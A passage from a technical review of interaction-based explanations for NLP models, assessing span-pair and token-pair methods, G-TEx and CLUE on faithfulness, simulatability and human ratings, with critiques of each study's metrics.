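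Rewarding readability is risky because an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of a judge who believes a plausible but false account of how a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend. It therefore makes sense to test faithfulness first and use human annotations to choose among the methods that pass. Disagreement with annotators is then informative, because if a faithful explanation names only "Nobody" where they linked it with "A man", the model is probably using a shortcut.

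## Whether interaction explanations are useful

Most of the evidence on whether interaction explanations help people is indirect. Researchers have trained one model to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, and have used span pairs to guide written explanations, which people then rated.

### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Sun and colleagues ran a direct comparison of the three forms of explanation. They fine-tuned BERT-base and BART-base on SNLI and FEVER and explained the predictions with three base methods:

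- The Shapley method gives single tokens approximate Shapley values and token pairs Bivariate Shapley scores.
- The attention method scores a token by the weight between it and the first token of the text, and a pair by the weights between its two tokens.
- The gradient method uses Integrated Gradients for tokens and layer-wise attention attribution for pairs.

In each case, the Louvain method then grouped the token pairs into span pairs. There were 12 settings, one for each combination of two models, two datasets and three base methods. The table shows the number of settings in which each form came first.

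| Measure | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with the words people marked | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Low complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The paper's text gives span pairs 9 wins on simulatability, but its tables show 10.

None of the three pair scores measures non-additivity, so the comparison tests pairs and spans as an explanation format. Its results may not apply to Shapley interaction scores or to methods such as SPEX.

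### Faithfulness with equal numbers of words

In the faithfulness tests, each form of explanation could use as many different words as the top three span pairs contained. Span pairs lost on comprehensiveness in every setting. Sun and colleagues attribute this to words in complete phrases that don't contribute to the prediction, such as the "are" in "are running".

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, span pairs always beat a random selection on comprehensiveness, whereas in the tests by Ray Choudhury and colleagues, random spans did better than the Louvain pairs. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results. Sun and colleagues count changed labels instead of dividing changes in probability by length, and two of their three base methods don't use raw attention weights.

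Span pairs ranked first on sufficiency in 7 settings, compared with about 4 expected for each form by chance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the coherence of the phrases. They may be right, but that would make the result weaker evidence of faithfulness, because natural-looking fragments have an advantage in this test whether or not they are faithful. On FEVER, both token pairs and span pairs also had trouble beating the random selection.

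Sun and colleagues argue that some applications don't need comprehensive explanations, because people prefer simple ones with few causes. This is reasonable for someone who wants a quick reason for a verdict. But someone checking whether a model relies on a person's gender needs to know all the causes, including the less important ones.

### Agreement with annotated pairs

The next test compared the explanations with human annotations from SpanEx, using average precision, which is high if the explanation ranks the items people marked near the top. When the scoring ignored how words were paired, the scores for BERT on SNLI ranged from 71 to 80 percent. Random words scored between 75 and 77 percent, presumably because the annotations cover much of these short sentences. Single-token explanations did worse than random words in 10 of the 12 settings.

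When the score also took the pairing into account, span pairs scored higher than token pairs in all 12 settings. But random span pairs also scored much higher than random token pairs. The table shows the score of the best of the three base methods for each form, as a percentage.

| Model and dataset | Span pairs | Random span pairs | Token pairs | Random token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 57.4 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 23.4 |
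| BART, SNLI | 47.3 | 28.3 | 35.2 | 13.8 |
| BERT, FEVER | 28.1 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 10.2 |
| BART, FEVER | 22.9 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Subtracting the random score from each result leaves span pairs ahead in only 6 of the 12 settings, five of them on FEVER. So a large part of their advantage comes from the format and would remain even if the explanation contained no information about the model.

The highest score in the table, 57.4, comes from attention weights in BERT's top layer. Those weights don't affect the prediction, so this explanation resembles human annotations without showing what the prediction depended on. By contrast, the Shapley method had good comprehensiveness but poor agreement on pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two properties trade off.

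### The simulator

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. Sun and colleagues replaced the person with a simulator, a second model with the same architecture as the first. They trained it to predict the first model's labels, whether or not those labels were correct. One simulator, A<sub>E</sub>, received each text with an explanation added to it (x<sub>E</sub>), and another, A<sub>0</sub>, received only the text x. The measure is the difference between their F1 scores:

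$$\text{Gain} = F_1\bigl(A_E(x_E), \hat y\bigr) - F_1\bigl(A_0(x), \hat y\bigr)$$

Here ŷ stands for the first model's predictions. The explanation consisted of the top span pair, or of enough tokens or token pairs to cover the same number of words. It was added either by putting brackets around the chosen words and a rank after them, with the same rank for both halves of a pair, or by listing the words or pairs at the end of the text. The table at the start of the comparison includes only the bracketed format.

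Without explanations, the simulators had F1 scores between 73.4 and 84.7. The best result for span pairs was a gain of 7.9 points, for BART on SNLI with Shapley scores, but single tokens gained 8.3 points in the same setting. These are the average gains over the two datasets and three base methods:

| Model and format | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, brackets | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
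| BERT, list | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| BART, brackets | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| BART, list | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Span pairs have the highest average in every row, about 1.5 points above single tokens overall, which is the paper's best evidence that they are useful. But they don't lead consistently in individual settings. With BERT and the list format, they came first in only two of six.

Token pairs did no better than single tokens, though we would expect them to if pairing helped. The benefit may come from complete phrases. A simulator might do just as well if its input had brackets around "Two women" and "Two men" but didn't indicate that the two phrases belong together. Sun and colleagues didn't test phrases without pairing, or the same phrases with their partners swapped, so their results can't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of using complete phrases.

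It is also unclear whether the simulators learned about the model or just got better at the task. The explained models had F1 scores of 84.9 to 89.5 on the correct labels, so a simulator that ignored the model and answered every question correctly would agree with it at about that rate. On FEVER, every simulator scored below this level. On SNLI, the best ones exceeded it by less than a point for BERT and about three points for BART, so they must have predicted some of the model's mistakes. Scoring the simulators only on examples the model got wrong would show more clearly whether explanations help people anticipate errors.

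Another problem is that the simulators received explanations during testing as well as training. The choice of which words to mark depends on the model's prediction, so it can reveal that prediction. For example, a worthless method could mark the first word for entailment, the second for neutral and the third for contradiction, and the simulator would learn the code and score nearly 100 percent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a written explanation can give away the label, but they don't consider this a concern for marked words, because marking adds nothing to the text.

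The case that interaction explanations help human users depends on earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues cite as showing that automated simulatability correlates with the results of human studies. But the simulators here learned from many labelled examples, while a user may see only a few explanations before having to rely on them.

### Complexity as entropy

The last measure asks how evenly an explanation spreads its scores. For the k highest-ranked items, with scores a<sub>i</sub>, the complexity is the entropy

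$$C = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} |a_j|}$$

Two items with scores of 7 and 1 have an entropy of 0.38. If both score 4, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two items. A low value means a few items stand out, so a reader can ignore the rest.

Sun and colleagues set k to the number of span pairs that Louvain found for the text. For BERT on FEVER with the attention method, single tokens and span pairs both had an average entropy of 2.22, and token pairs had 3.07. These values correspond to about 9 and 22 equally important items. Token pairs had the highest entropy in 9 of the 12 settings and often did worse than randomly generated scores.

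Part of this result follows from the choice of k. A text with dozens of words has hundreds of token pairs, and the strongest 20 or so often have similar scores, which raises the entropy. The list of span pairs includes the weakest ones, which lowers its entropy. The measure also counts a pair of seven-word phrases as one item, the same as a single word. It also favors explanations that concentrate their scores on a few items, whether or not those items matter to the model. For example, a method that gives one random word a score of 1 and all others 0 has a complexity of 0.

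### Small models and flattened pairs

The paper lists several limitations. The models are small, and Sun and colleagues left out decoder-only models because of the computation required. Both tasks compare two texts, so the results may not hold for tasks with one text or three. The study involved no human users. The comparison controls only for the number of words and flattens the pairs into individual words, so the faithfulness tests can't measure whether an explanation pairs the words correctly.

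Scoring pairs did not guarantee an advantage over scoring single tokens. In Ye and colleagues' test with realistic edits, two of the three pair methods did worse than single-token scores.

### G-TEx

Span pairs can also be useful as raw material. Many models can explain their answers in fluent sentences, but the sentences may not reflect how the model reached the answer. G-TEx, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, tries to make such explanations more faithful by giving the model information about which input words mattered. It works in four steps:

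1. Fine-tune T5-large or BART-large to predict only the label.
2. Extract important tokens, token pairs or span pairs from this model's attention weights.
3. Turn them into a graph with the words as nodes.
4. Insert a graph neural network layer three quarters of the way through the encoder, and train the whole model to write a label followed by an explanation.

The main version of the new layer combines each word's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. If the graph links "women" to "men", each word's vector then includes some information about the other before the model writes its explanation.

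Yuan and colleagues tested faithfulness by inserting random adjectives before nouns, in 16 different ways for each input. If an insertion changes the label, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. An example counts as unfaithful if at least one of these explanations omits the word. The table shows the percentage of all examples that were unfaithful, averaged over five training runs. e-SNLI is SNLI with written explanations, and the task in ComVE is to identify which of two statements goes against common sense.

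| Model and dataset | No guidance | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 17.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| BART, e-SNLI | 22.5 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.6 |
| T5, ComVE | 69.0 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| BART, ComVE | 70.5 | 58.3 | 68.1 | 63.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that pairs work better when a task compares two parts of the input, and single tokens work better when it doesn't. The results on ComVE, where the first part of the input is always the same question, clearly support the claim about single tokens. With T5, guidance from pairs even made the explanations less faithful than no guidance. The evidence that pairs work better for comparisons is weak. On e-SNLI, span pairs beat tokens by 1.0 points with T5 and 0.1 with BART, while results typically varied by 1 to 2 points between training runs.

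On ECQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about common sense, the three forms were within a point of each other with T5. With BART, every method, including the baselines, produced only unfaithful explanations, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

The graphs also make this an imperfect comparison of tokens and pairs, because the token graphs contain pairs too. For token highlights, G-TEx selects the top 30 percent of words and links each one to all the others. If "women", "men", "running" and "walking" are all selected, the graph contains the correct pairs along with the wrong ones.

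Some of the improvement may have little to do with explanations, because the percentages in the table fall not only when explanations mention more of the inserted words but also when fewer insertions change the label. Among the ComVE examples whose label changed with T5, 92.4 percent of explanations were unfaithful without guidance and 90.5 percent with token guidance. Almost all of the fall from 69.0 to 57.5 therefore happened because insertions changed the label less often. On e-SNLI the explanations themselves improved, from 47.7 percent unfaithful to between 33 and 34 percent for all three forms.

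Three PhD students also rated 100 explanations from each version of T5 on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the scores for overall quality:

| Dataset | No guidance | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 6.28 | 6.06 | 6.37 | 6.26 |
| ECQA | 5.53 | 5.20 | 5.61 | 5.63 |

Raters scored explanations guided by pairs 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than those guided by tokens, but barely higher than those without guidance. The raters agreed only weakly, with average agreement of 0.29 on e-SNLI and 0.18 on ECQA. They judged the quality of the sentences and never saw the pairs used to guide them.

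### CLUE

CLUE, by Sun, Warren and colleagues, applies span pairs to a more practical problem, explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain. The model may be unsure about a claim because two pieces of evidence disagree, but a fact-checker who sees only "I am 73% confident" can't tell which passages to look at. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". The entropy is 0.39 if the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.10 if they are all equal.

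The method then puts the three highest-ranked span pairs, each labelled as an agreement, a disagreement or unrelated, into a prompt with an instruction to explain how they affect the model's confidence. A second version also steers attention while the model writes. In 100 selected attention heads, it multiplies the weights on all words outside the three pairs by 0.01, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. In the baseline, the model is prompted to find the relevant conflicts and agreements itself.

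To test faithfulness, Sun, Warren and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb and measured how much the entropy changed. They then correlated the size of this change with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A positive correlation means that explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. The team tested three models on 600 examples from each of two datasets of claims with evidence, HealthVer (health) and DRUID (real-world fact checks).

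| Model and dataset | Baseline prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE did better in every case than the baseline, whose explanations were slightly misleading by this measure. With steering, four of CLUE's six correlations were statistically significant. But the correlations are very small, so CLUE's explanations are slightly informative. Even the highest correlation, 0.102, means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in how much that word changed the model's uncertainty.

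It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the span pairs, because the written explanations often left them out. The explanations covered 8 to 34 percent of the pairs in the prompt without steering, and 15 to 44 percent with it. Steering gave the largest improvement in the table for OLMo on DRUID, although those explanations covered only 15 percent of the pairs, and 70 percent of the pairs they mentioned were not among those supplied. CLUE might work partly because any list of specific phrases makes a model write about the given text. The main comparison lacks a control with random span pairs, which would test this, and one with highlighted words, which would show whether pairs work better than highlighting.

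CLUE's prompt also contains relation labels that the baseline didn't have. These came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the ones being explained. Using GPT-4o seems to matter less, since explanations were only slightly worse when Qwen2.5-14B supplied the labels instead.

The faithfulness test checks whether explanations mention inserted words, but CLUE's main claim is that uncertainty comes from particular conflicts. A more direct test of that claim would edit the conflict. If an explanation attributes the model's uncertainty to a disagreement between two passages, changing one to agree with the other should make the model more certain, and changing a pair of phrases that the explanation describes as unrelated should make little difference.

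### How people ranked CLUE's explanations

Twelve people recruited online ranked explanations that Qwen2.5-14B generated for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from the baseline and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. Sun, Warren and colleagues report that CLUE ranked first at least about twice as often as the baseline.

| Criterion | Baseline ranked first | CLUE ranked first |
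|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28% | 73% |
| Coverage | 28% | 72% |
| Non-redundancy | 25% | 76% |
| Consistency | 29% | 72% |
| Overall quality | 33% | 68% |

The two columns add up to about 100 percent, so the CLUE column apparently combines both versions. If people had ranked the three explanations at random, one of the two CLUE versions would have come first 67 percent of the time, and the result for overall quality is almost exactly that. Participants modestly preferred CLUE on the other criteria, with helpfulness 6 points above chance. Agreement among participants was moderate to low.

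Steering gave higher faithfulness scores, but the version without it ranked slightly higher for overall quality. Sun, Warren and colleagues suggest that the steered model writes less natural sentences because it sticks to the span pairs, which are sometimes fragments. If so, better span boundaries might improve both faithfulness and overall quality.

### Tests with people who have to decide

A ranking shows which explanation people like, but not whether it helps them make a better decision. Sun describes a study with Greta Warren and others, *Show Me the Evidence* (2026), that comes closer to measuring this. Participants saw a claim and a model's verdict and had to decide whether to accept the verdict. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict, others got a written explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest got neither. All participants could open two passages of evidence.

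Participants mainly used the evidence. For every claim, 64 percent of participants opened both passages, and only three participants never opened any. They also found the explanations useful, especially when the model was right or very certain, with no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation. The explanations didn't make participants rely too much on the model, and participants often used the evidence to catch explanations that were convincing but misleading.

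This study tested written explanations, not span pairs, but it suggests a use for span pairs. If people are going to check the evidence anyway, a link from a phrase in the claim to a phrase in the evidence could help them find the relevant part. In a long passage, that might save time even if the link is an imperfect account of the model's reasoning. But it could also draw their attention away from a sentence that contradicts the verdict.

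None of the experiments described here showed people token or span pairs and measured whether their decisions improved. Sun and colleagues propose a display of highlighted words and interactions for studying people's preferences. A stronger study would highlight the same phrases for every participant. One group would see only the highlights, a second would also see the explanation's links between phrases, and a third would see those links rearranged. Participants would then predict how the model's verdict changes after an edit to the evidence. If the explanation's links helped more than the rearranged ones, the benefit would have to come from which phrases were linked.

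For current decoder models, researchers could build such a study on cases where they know which text the model used. Sun's thesis includes such a benchmark for single-token highlights. It gives a model a passage that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give, so the answer shows whether the model followed the passage. Across five models, widely used methods such as gradients were poor at indicating this, and the position of the relevant text in the prompt biased all the methods. The benchmark hasn't included pair scores, but it would suit them, especially in the versions with two passages, where a method has to identify which passage the model connected with the query.
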